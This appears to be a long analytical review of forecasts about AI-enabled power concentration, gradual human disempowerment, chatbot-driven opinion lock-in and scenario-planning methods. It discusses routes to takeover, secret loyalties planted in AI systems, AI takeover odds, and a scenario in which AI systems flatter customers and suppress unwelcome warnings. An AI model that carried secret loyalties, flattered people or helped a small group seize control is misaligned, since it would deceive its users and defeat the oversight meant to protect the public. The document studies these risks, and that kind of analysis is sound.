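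The autocracy's rulers already hold power at home, so they wouldn't need a coup. They would still need to get ahead of everyone else, and theft could help them do it. In an interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a former head of safety at the United States government's main AI agency, considers what would happen if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it for safety reasons. He thinks there is a good chance that the systems, or the methods for building them, would leak or be stolen. A slowdown in the democracies could therefore make this route more likely unless the companies also improved their security.

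One-man rule can also make a government worse at using its resources. A Los Angeles Times column, *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026), describes Chinese officials who hide bad news from Xi Jinping and wait for his explicit instructions before acting. AI advisers might fix this by giving a ruler accurate information and carrying out routine decisions, but only if the ruler wanted to hear the truth.

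In a democracy, the head of government has legal authority over the army and police, and the company has the AI, so each has something the other needs. An alliance also removes the company's biggest obstacle, which is opposition from the government.

That obstacle is the main reason nonplus gives company leaders only about 8%. It wouldn't apply to leaders allied with the government, so the 8% presumably covers those who act without such an alliance. If so, routes involving a head of government must account for roughly 12 to 15 of the 23 percentage points, which leaves at most 3 or 4 for everyone else, such as military officers acting alone.

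The 8% would be too low if governments failed to notice what a company was doing. Secret loyalties are designed to go unnoticed, and Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to introduce them. A government might also notice too late. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another, but considers the situation especially precarious if there is an intelligence explosion. If AI research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A government might need most of those three months to decide what to do.

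### Adding routes without counting anything twice

Suppose a president and a company leader would each have a 10% chance of taking over if the other didn't exist. Adding these gives 20%, but this counts twice any case in which both would have succeeded. The rule for two routes is

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*)

If the two chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both attempts would have worked, so the total chance is 19%. But the chances may well be related, because a weak legislature would help both the president and the company leader. If there is a 6% chance that both would have worked, the total is 14%.

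A forecaster can avoid the subtraction by estimating how likely each person is to take over first. Only one person can be first, so these probabilities don't overlap. If the president and the company leader would each win half of the races between them, each has a 7% chance of taking over first, for a total of 14%. Blocking one route may therefore help less than its probability suggests. If a new law prevented the company leader from taking over, the total would fall from 14% to 10%, not 7%, because the president would win the races that the company leader would have won.

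The forecaster also has to assign each scenario to one route. For example, a president might take power with a company's help and then lose it to the company's chief executive. The forecaster could count that scenario under either route, but not both.

Carlsmith's critics worried that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely. Splitting it into many routes can make it look too likely, because people often hesitate to give any vivid scenario less than 1% or 2%. Twelve separate routes at 2% each add up to 24%, but if the right figure for each is 0.5%, the total should be 6%. The total can also come out too low, because a forecaster who overlooks a route in effect gives it a probability of zero.

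To reach the estimates, nonplus combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. An example with invented numbers shows what this kind of model can do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that an autocracy catches up with the leading democracies, a 50% chance that it then pulls far ahead, a 50% chance that fewer than 25 people control its AI, and a 70% chance that they stay in control. The route then has a probability of

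0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07

or 7%. If every input were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 14%, and if every input were ten points lower, it would be 3%. Few people could say with confidence that their guess about such a question was within ten points of the right answer, so it is unsurprising that nonplus describes the ranges as wide.

The model is still useful as a check on intuition. A forecaster who guessed 20% for the whole route would have to say which of the four inputs was too low. But if all the inputs are guesses, the calculation adds no evidence about any of them. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed enormously, and there is no obvious reason to expect closer agreement here.

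### The effect of the two conditions

Anyone who quotes the 23% without its conditions makes the danger sound more likely than nonplus claims. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century and that developers have a 60% chance of solving alignment if it does. The chance that both conditions hold and a small group also takes control is then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.097

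or about 10%. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance of solved alignment if it arrives | Chance that both happen and fewer than 25 people end up in control |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 90% | 14% |
| 70% | 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 6% |
| 70% | 30% | 5% |

A few people could also end up in control if one of the conditions fails, so these figures don't give the total chance of that outcome. AI that falls short of superintelligence might still replace enough soldiers and officials to keep a dictator in power. If the chance of a few people ending up in control were 5% whenever either condition failed, those cases would add about 3 percentage points to the 10%.

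In the table, better alignment also makes this danger more likely, because an unreliable AI system is less useful for a coup. If the chance of superintelligence stays at 70%, raising the chance of solved alignment from 60% to 90% raises the result from 10% to 14%. Failing to solve alignment might let AI systems take over instead, so this isn't a reason to leave alignment unsolved. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

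People might avoid a takeover without solving alignment, for example by keeping untrustworthy systems under close guard, so that even chance should not be used as the chance of solved alignment. Simply adding the 23% to Carlsmith's estimate would also be wrong, because his estimate covers only the years to 2070 and already allows for the chance that dangerous AI never arrives.

Multiplying also works only if the 23% is a fair average across the ways alignment might be solved. A government might solve it by merging the leading companies into one secret project, which would give a few officials exclusive access to the best AI. Or several countries might solve it slowly and share the results. A small group would be much more likely to take control in the first case than in the second, so a forecaster who learned which one was coming should change the 23% as well as the chance that alignment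 is solved.

Some people doubt that the human and AI dangers can be separated. In *New 80k problem profile*, which announces the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar reports the objection that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time which kind was happening. A president might believe that the AI was obedient and find out after the coup that it wasn't. That case would fall outside the 23%, even though it would have looked exactly like one of the routes until the end.

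### From taking power to keeping it

The estimate is about who *ends up* controlling the future, so a group that takes over for twenty years and then falls shouldn't count. Like Carlsmith's fifth premise, the 23% therefore combines two claims, that a small group takes power and that the group keeps it. For example, the 23% could come from a 29% chance of taking power and an 80% chance of then keeping it. Someone who accepted the 29% but put the chance of keeping power at 20% would arrive at about 6%.

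Davidson and colleagues argue that after a coup the new rulers could replace even their loyal supporters with AI, which would give them an "unprecedentedly stable" hold on power. *Regime Fragility in the United States* (Armitage, 2026) cites data from the political scientist Milan Svolik in which insiders brought down two-thirds of the dictators. But if the other dangers stayed constant, removing that one would only triple the average reign, leaving it far from permanent.

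The two conditions make it easier for a regime to become permanent. Solved alignment addresses much of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's concern about drift, and superintelligence would help the regime find and prevent other dangers. But their argument also required an institution with no serious rivals. An autocracy that had overtaken every other country might meet that requirement, but a president who had taken over a single democracy would still have other countries to contend with.

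Concentrated power could outlast any particular ruler. If twenty people seize control and then fight among themselves, the survivors will be an even smaller group. If somebody steals the passwords that control the ruler's obedient AI, it will obey the thief. Foreign rivals won't necessarily return power to the public either, because they may be dictatorships too. Power stops being concentrated only if somebody shares it with many more people, and palace coups lead to that much less often than to a new dictator.

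Rulers might give up power voluntarily, and even a small yearly chance of this would add up over the centuries. They could prevent it by binding themselves and their successors in advance, so the claim that their control would be permanent depends partly on whether they would want to do so. MacAskill has a low opinion of the sort of people who become dictators, which is a reason to think they might.

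### Reasons for a lower or higher figure

Hanson has long doubted that any one power will take over the world. His argument about competition implies that if several countries have powerful AI, each can stop the others from gaining control. The reply is that a balance of power between countries doesn't guarantee one within them. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post from the AI safety group EuroSafeAI, argues that automation alone would shift power away from workers even if no country had a decisive lead. Rivalry between countries is therefore a reason to doubt that one group will rule the world, but a weaker reason to expect that most people will keep their influence.

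Democracies also check their leaders through professional norms and the many officials who can each block a decision, but the EuroSafeAI post points out that these checks work only if a would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate. The post also cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 has ever fallen, though it says Turkey may now be an exception. This record would support a very low estimate if AI didn't change what keeps democracies stable. But if AI greatly reduced workers' share of economic output, currently about 55%, governments would depend less on taxing wages and might come to resemble oil states, which don't have a good political record.

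New checks could replace some of the old ones. Developers could build AI systems that refuse illegal orders from operators, and governments could require several people to approve any major military action. Davidson and colleagues also recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would lower the estimate only if countries adopted them before anyone had enough power to refuse them.

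Open models, which anyone can download and run, give more people access to AI, but they don't necessarily spread power as widely. Running AI on a large scale takes many chips, and a small number of companies make those chips and own the data centres. A thousand groups with the same model don't have equal power if one of them can run a million copies and the others can run only ten each.

Hadshar's more hopeful reason is that most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, because they could lose out to a rival. A general, a billionaire and a senator all have more to gain from the present system than from somebody else's dictatorship. But fear of losing can also make people try to seize power themselves, since that may be the safest choice if they think a rival is about to do so.

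Others give reasons for a higher estimate, but no comparable figures. *Liberty by design up to speed version* argues that better laws could not control an executive branch with superintelligence unless oversight and enforcement also improved. On that view, the checks that might stop a democratic leader are weaker than they look. Cotra's concern about companies is also a reason to doubt the 8%.

Governments could try to remove the danger posed by AI companies by taking them over, but that might make another route to concentrated power easier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS in September 2026 that he worried one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company. He preferred some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. If a single government took over every leading AI company,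 it might eliminate most of the 8% but give its leader everything an alliance with one of them would have provided.

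## Gradual disempowerment: a forecast built on feedback loops

People could lose control of the future even if no dictator or AI system tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025, a shorter version of a paper posted that January) that this could happen through many small decisions, each reasonable on its own. Companies would replace staff with AI because it was cheaper, officials would rely on it because it was better informed, and audiences would choose AI-made work because they enjoyed it more.

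### Why institutions have needed people

People influence economies, governments and cultures partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, shopping and running companies, and partly because these systems need them. A government that ruins its workers loses taxes, soldiers and officials. A culture whose ideas stop its members from working or raising children tends to die out. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions have served people's interests in large part because they depend on people, and that AI would remove this dependence.

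The change could begin well before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, employers may still prefer them. Important work would then gradually move away from what people value while people were still doing some of it.

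Each system can normally help correct the others, but all three would weaken at once. A government could restrain companies, but it would depend on them for revenue. Voters could restrain the government, but AI would produce most of what they read and watch. Consumers could refuse to pay for harmful content, but those who had lost their wages would have less spending to withhold.

### One trip round the loop

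The link between jobs and politics shows how the decline could feed itself:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, and income moves from wages to the owners of AI.
2. The government collects less tax from wages and more from AI companies.
3. Officials pay more attention to those companies and less to workers, whose strikes and lost earnings now cost the state little.
4. The government relaxes limits on automation or spends less on training people, so companies replace more workers.

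*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to those of oil states, but the precedent is mixed. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and several Gulf monarchies provide generous benefits to citizens who cannot vote them out. The Gulf cases suggest that people could stay comfortable for a long time after losing political influence.

How much damage the loop does depends on its strength. Suppose automation first cuts workers' share of national income by 4 percentage points, and each point lost leads, through politics, to another *k* points. If *k* is less than 1, the total loss is

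4 / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, workers lose 8 points before the decline stops, and if it is 0.9, they lose 40. If *k* is 1 or more, the decline continues until workers have nothing left to lose or something outside the loop intervenes. The argument gives reasons to think *k* is positive, but *k* is positive in all of these cases.

A feedback loop can also amplify improvements. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why the economy, culture and state, which start in good order, would not keep one another that way. The best answer is that competition continually pushes companies and countries to automate. A company that refuses may lose customers to one that does, and a country that refuses may fall behind its rivals.

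### From declining influence to permanent loss

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, mainly because strikes, mutinies and other means people have used to regain influence would no longer work. Reforming one system might not help for long either. For example, politicians who answered to AI companies could repeal a law that guaranteed everyone an income.

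The feedback loops explain why recovery would get harder, but not why it would become practically impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest scoring effective human influence from 0 to 1, and note that a low score describes only the moment of measurement. To show that a loss was permanent, a forecaster would need evidence that the yearly chance of recovery was close to zero or kept falling.

People might also lose the skills they would need to regain control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of GRADUAL DISEMPOWERMENT in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that governments prioritise visible crises over slow structural risks and gradually lose the capacity to recover. Mathematical models of thinking ability show when such a loss would be reversible.

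In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), human ability *H* changes at the rate

*a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*

where *u* is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, *a* is how fast they learn by thinking for themselves, *b* is how fast their ability decays through disuse, and *r* is the effect of measures such as education. If *a* equals *b* and *r* is zero, ability settles at 1 when people hand over half their thinking and at 0.25 when they hand over four-fifths. But if they return to handing over half, it climbs back to 1. A lasting loss would require something more, such as people relying on AI more heavily as their ability fell.

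*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) adds a threshold. In its model, people with too little ability can no longer rebuild it, even if AI use is low enough for more capable people to stay capable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country's ability to govern itself without AI is *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each year that ability grows by *g* × *z*² × (1 − *z*) through practice and shrinks by 0.16 × *z* as experts retire.

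- While *g* is 1, any country that starts above 0.2 ends up at 0.8, and any country that starts below 0.2 sinks to zero.
- If officials let AI do more of the work and *g* falls to 0.6, ability sinks towards zero from any starting point.
- A country that started at 0.8 would take about 65 years to fall to 0.2. If it restored the old amount of practice before then, it would recover. If it waited longer, the same reform would fail.

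So whether a decline is reversible depends on the shape of the equations, which nobody has established for real governments. The direction of change is also uncertain. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI can strengthen human reasoning under some conditions and weaken it under others.

### What would show it happening

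The argument for gradual disempowerment supports a direction of change, but not a date or a probability. Those would require estimates of the speed of automation, the strength of the feedback loop and the strength of any resistance. Carlsmith attaches a probability to each of his premises, so readers can at least identify which number they dispute.

It can still be tested one link at a time:

| Part of the loop | What to measure | What would count against the forecast |
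|---|---|---|
| Jobs and taxes | The shares of government revenue that come from wages and from AI companies | Wages still provide most revenue after widespread automation |
| Taxes and political influence | How often governments side with voters when AI companies want something else | Voters win as often as before, even where wage taxes have collapsed |
| Control of decisions | How many of the people or systems needed to settle a decision are human | Humans can still block most important decisions |
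| Culture | How much of what people read and watch is made by AI, and who decides its message | AI makes most of it, but people's choices still determine which ideas spread |
| Ability to reverse | How long an organisation takes to return decisions to its staff | The time stays short as AI use grows |

The rows on control and reversal follow recommendations by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They want organisations to track the human membership of "decisive coalitions" over many years, because no single change may look alarming, and to keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to return to human decisions. A tax office could test whether it still has this expertise and knowledge by having its staff process a sample of returns without AI every year.

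If voters lost influence before revenue from wage taxes fell, something other than this loop would be responsible. Countries will automate at different speeds, so researchers could check whether those that depend least on workers' taxes are the first to neglect voters.

### Whether owners and voters would stay in control

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that this would disempower everyone. People own the companies, land and machines, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition between them may push their wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments can tax whatever is left. He therefore expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people, which would be bad for most but would leave some humans in charge.

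Davidson's argument depends on owners' capital growing as fast as the rest of the economy. Suppose people control 99% of all capital, and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody control the other 1%. If people's capital grows by 5% a year and the AI-run capital by 8%, the AI-run share reaches half after about 163 years. If the AI-run capital grows by 15%, it takes about 50. Davidson replies that owners can have AI invest for them, in which case both kinds of capital would grow equally fast and their shares would stay the same.

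Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Property is secure only while the state protects it, and a person with no wages has nothing to fall back on if that protection fails. He also pointed out that Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. His co-author David Duvenaud similarly told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industrialisation coming, but most of the new wealth went to other people.

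Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and rebels overthrew James II, so the closest parallel would be a violent AI takeover. The aristocrats are a better precedent for gradual disempowerment, because people can fall behind as they did without anyone taking their property. But the industrialists who overtook them were also human, so neither example shows how all humans could lose out.

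Voters might also use the law to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company through which AI systems could hold resources, and considers whether this would speed up disempowerment. It argues that people could still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the gains to those who had lost their jobs. The token-tax proposal depends on the same powers, but its supporters want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have an incentive to do so. Legal rights are therefore a stronger defence at the start of the decline than at the end, when officials may have little reason to honour them.

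### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies would be disempowered if developers had solved alignment. Truthful AI advisers would tell these leaders what was coming. There might be only a few dozen of them, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Nonplus gives a 23% chance that a small group takes control, also assuming solved alignment. Applying Davidson's ratio to that figure would give about 2%, though this combines two rough guesses.

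Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks his argument still works if AI does what its developer wants and approves of. A government's AI might then serve the government as an institution, and the officials nominally in charge would approve whatever it recommended. Davidson asks why those officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. Whether they could change them would be a practical test of corrigibility.

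Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their systems for sale. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings. People who keep handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it and dismiss anyone who objects. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because employees would want honest AI and customers would need accurate answers to questions they could check. A co-author of the original paper suggested that some leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does as it pleases.

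If the decline is slow, people will also have time to study it and respond, with AI to help them. Davidson sees this as a reason to leave much of the work until later. Waiting would be sensible if people remained able to respond, but the decline might damage that ability first. In the invented example above, a government that acted after 50 years would recover and one that acted after 70 would not, even if nothing dramatic happened in between.

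Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. People organise, go to court and fight over new technology, and they respond to what they expect as well as what has already happened. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could therefore provoke a backlash that makes it false. He coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

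Jedlička is right that any estimate of the loop's strength has to include resistance. If *k* is 0.9 without resistance and 0.6 with it, the total loss in the earlier example falls from 40 points to 10. But he shows only that more futures are possible than these scenarios describe, and some of them could be worse. For example, a violent conflict might lead governments to hand more of their security to AI. Institutions also may not adapt unless people make them. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions, and warns that inequality would otherwise far exceed anything seen so far.

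Another dispute is whether a slow decline would have the chance to happen. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* accepts the model's feedback loops but questions the assumption that AI is already aligned well enough for the process to begin. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit agrees that his argument matters most if people don't lose control rapidly first, and says that a gradual decline would make coups more likely. A forecaster who adds the probability of gradual decline to those of coups and AI takeovers may therefore count some futures twice.

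### A smaller loop between chatbots and their users

Researchers cannot experiment on a whole civilisation, but they can study smaller feedback loops. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines one in which chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from those people. The paper suggests this could lead a population to settle on false beliefs and hold them so confidently that contrary evidence barely changes them.

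In one mathematical model, an AI system advises a group of people who are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines everyone's opinions and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence even though it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then includes that increased confidence in its next report.

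If there are *N* − 1 people, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, the group is certain to miss the truth when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side plays the same role as *k* in the jobs example. It is the factor by which an opinion's weight grows on each trip round the loop. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, it equals 4. After ten trips, an early opinion carries about a million times its original weight, while new measurements keep arriving at the same rate. The random errors in the earliest measurements therefore determine what everyone ends up believing. When Qiu and colleagues set the left-hand side to 0.9, their simulated groups found the right answer, but when they set it to 1.1, all 15 groups settled on a wrong one.

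With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1. People and AI systems may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so lock-in among hundreds of millions of users may not be as easy as this result implies. The result also assumes that nobody ever realises they are counting evidence twice. Fact-checking, or AI that learned from experiments instead of people's opinions, could pull the group back towards the truth.

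Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with written opinions. They had a small language model play 100 people, each with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for young people. The same model played a trusted expert, who read all the opinions and announced a combined view. After 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics had gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

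This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the simulation's design made agreement likely. All the simulated people were copies of one model, the researchers told them how much to trust the expert, and they received no new facts. Real users differ more from one another, and they can learn from friends, newspapers and experience.

### What the chat logs show

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

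Their main measure of diversity takes two concepts at random from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. It divides the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch, averages the result over all pairs, and converts the average to a logarithmic scale. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a branch of 1,000, the average ratio is 1,000 and the score is

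(log 1,000,000 − log 1,000) / log 1,000,000 = 0.5

The score is very sensitive to repetition. If 99% of pairs are completely unrelated and 1% are identical, it falls to about 0.33. A few popular subjects, perhaps after a major news event, could therefore lower it a lot even if most conversations stayed as varied as before. The score measures which subjects people mention, not what they think about them, so two users who argue opposite sides on abortion both count as mentioning abortion.

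The logs covered one update of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues looked for a sudden bend in the diversity trend at each update, since most other influences change smoothly. On the main measure, they found a statistically significant downward bend all three times. But over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations, so there was no general decline.

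A separate analysis of the heaviest users gives a better idea of the size of the effect. On the main measure, each update was followed by a fall of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The estimated effect was negative in all six versions of the analysis, but significant in only two.

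Several things other than a feedback loop could explain these falls. A new version might attract different users or be better at particular tasks, which would change what people asked about. Some users might have moved to rival chatbots. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap. The analysis of heavy users allows for some of these, including the gap and differences between individuals, but Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity fell.

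The logs also aren't enough to confirm the full feedback loop, in which new versions of the model learn opinions that earlier versions spread to users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what it trained the new versions on. If a new version simply led people to discuss fewer subjects, diversity would fall without any feedback from users to the model.

Even confirming a loop would not prove lasting lock-in. A year of data can't show whether a change will persist for decades, and a narrower range of subjects doesn't mean that people can no longer change their minds. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for some users but not others. To test reversibility in such a trial, researchers could also give people evidence against a belief that the chatbot had reinforced, restore the original answers, and measure how many changed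 their minds and how long it took.

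## Screening scenarios: from millions of combinations to a few

The argument for gradual disempowerment gives a direction of change but no probability. Some planners think nobody can honestly say much more about AI's long-run effects, so they describe several possible futures, called scenarios, without claiming which is most likely. A government can then ask how a policy would turn out in each one.

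Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, gives several reasons to distrust the forecasts. AI experts disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Skilled forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but they have no past cases of transformative AI to draw on. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the crowd on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. A more favourable analysis of other Metaculus questions still found that those about AI were harder to predict than most.

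Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when analysts can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science applies the term to cases where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and it doesn't think more data or calculation would help.

### Judging pairs instead of whole futures

A planner who imagines a few futures will probably pick familiar ones. In morphological analysis, the planner guards against this by listing the uncertain factors, giving each a few possible values, and initially treating every combination of one value per factor as a possible future.

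Ten factors with five values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Judging them all at a minute each would take more than 18 years without a break, so the planner judges pairs of values instead. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values. That makes 1,125 judgements, or about 19 hours' work.

Suppose one factor is when AGI arrives and another is who controls it. "AGI never arrives" contradicts "one company controls AGI", so the planner strikes out every combination that contains both. This removes one combination in 25, or 390,625 in total.

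The number that survive depends heavily on how strict the planner is. This table gives the average number left if the strikes fall at random:

| Share of the 1,125 pairs struck out | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 970,000 |
| 10% | about 85,000 |
| 20% | about 425 |
| 30% | about 1 |

Two careful teams could easily disagree about one pair in ten, which would leave one team with 200 times as many futures as the other. A final list may therefore be short only because the judges were strict.

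Judging pairs also misses some contradictions. Suppose only the United States can build advanced AI, the United States bans it, and companies build more of it every year. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't.

### Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's study

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022; published in *Futures* in 2023) was an early attempt to apply morphological analysis to advanced AI. It uses 14 factors, which cover the technology (such as how capable AI becomes and how suddenly), the world around it (such as whether countries cooperate or race) and control (such as how strict companies' safety standards are). Four factors have four values and ten have three, which gives 4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544 combinations.

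They then surveyed people at universities, AI companies, government bodies and organisations that study existential risk, and recruited others through online forums about AI alignment. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on its impact, which many people found harder to judge. Respondents also rated their own expertise, and beginners' answers varied far more than those of self-described experts.

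What appears to be their survey form, *Instructions*, asked for likelihood in bands that ran from "very unlikely" (5–20%) to "very likely" (80–95%). It treated likelihood and plausibility as the same thing, the habit that van der Helm had warned against. These are some of the average ratings:

| Value | Likelihood | Impact out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving goal alignment remains the main technical problem | 74% | 70 |
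| Countries race to dominate AI | 67% | 86 |
| AI systems' pursuit of power is the main technical problem | 65% | 84 |
| AI leaps from human level to superintelligence within days | 45% | 88 |
| Advanced AI arrives within 20 years | 42% | 78 |
| AI barely improves on the systems of 2022 | 27% | 41 |

People rated the likelihood of each value separately, so these likelihoods are not ordinary probabilities. The averages for the three possible arrival periods (under 20 years, 20 to 40, and over 40) add up to 151%.

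Combining the ratings made this worse. Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of values by averaging their likelihoods. AGI had a likelihood of 51% and a competitive, fairly rapid transition had 55%, so the pair got 53%. But a pair can't be more likely than its less likely member, so the likelihood of both is at most 51%. If the two were independent, it would be 28%.

The study kept 1,120 pairs of values after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. But its 14 factors can form only 981 different pairs, so the total must include repeats or extra items. It is therefore unclear how many real contradictions the study removed.

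A computer then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The analyst chooses how many groups such a program makes, so the study didn't discover that there are four main futures. Two values could also land in the same group because people had rated them alike, whether or not they were likely to occur together. Kilian and colleagues used the groups to write four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | When advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
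|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and AI progresses slowly | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | A few Western companies gain enormous power, and institutions can't keep up | 2042–2062 | Gradual damage to society |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI agents become powerful by working together | 2042–2062 | Misaligned goals in systems that nobody oversees as a whole |
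| Emergence | A secretive project in Asia makes a sudden leap during an arms race | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

Emergence scored as the least likely and the most damaging. It is also the closest to the takeover that Carlsmith analysed, but the 65% rating for power-seeking measures how likely it was to become the most common and dangerous technical problem, not the chance of a takeover. The impact question covered effects on "society and security" but not how long they would last. Kilian and colleagues suggest that algorithms' influence on people's preferences and decisions could span generations, which resembles gradual disempowerment, but no survey question tested that.

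The study is now mainly a record of what informed people thought in 2022, and some of it is already out of date. AI has improved far more than it does in the Balancing Act scenario. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks a leading system could complete in about half of its attempts rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Existing methods have continued to produce large gains, as they do in the Emergence scenario, but American companies still lead, as most respondents expected.

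Convergence Analysis later raised the more basic objection that the four scenarios summarise expert forecasts, so they can be only as accurate as those forecasts. Planners who turned to scenarios because they distrusted experts would still be relying on experts. Larger surveys have followed, including *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected ratings from 272 experts, but surveying more experts doesn't resolve the objection.

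### Cross-impact balance analysis

A combination without contradictions can still be unstable if some of its parts push against others. Analysts can use cross-impact balance analysis to find such combinations. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle described the method in 2006, and *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) examines how it behaves.

Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. In this invented example, +2 means the state in the row clearly promotes the state in the column, and −2 means it clearly hinders it.

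| | Rivalry | Cooperation | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | Weak safety rules | Strong safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivalry** | – | – | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Cooperation** | – | – | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| **Fast AI progress** | +2 | −2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Slow AI progress** | −1 | +1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **Weak safety rules** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| **Strong safety rules** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

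To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the influences on each factor's possible states from the states chosen for the other two factors. The scenario is consistent if each factor's chosen state has a total at least as high as any of its alternatives.

| Scenario | Factor | Total for the chosen state | Total for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, fast progress, weak rules | Relations | 2 + 1 = +3 | −3 |
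| | Progress | 2 + 1 = +3 | −3 |
| | Rules | 2 + 1 = +3 | −3 |
| Rivalry, fast progress, strong rules | Relations | 2 − 1 = +1 | −1 |
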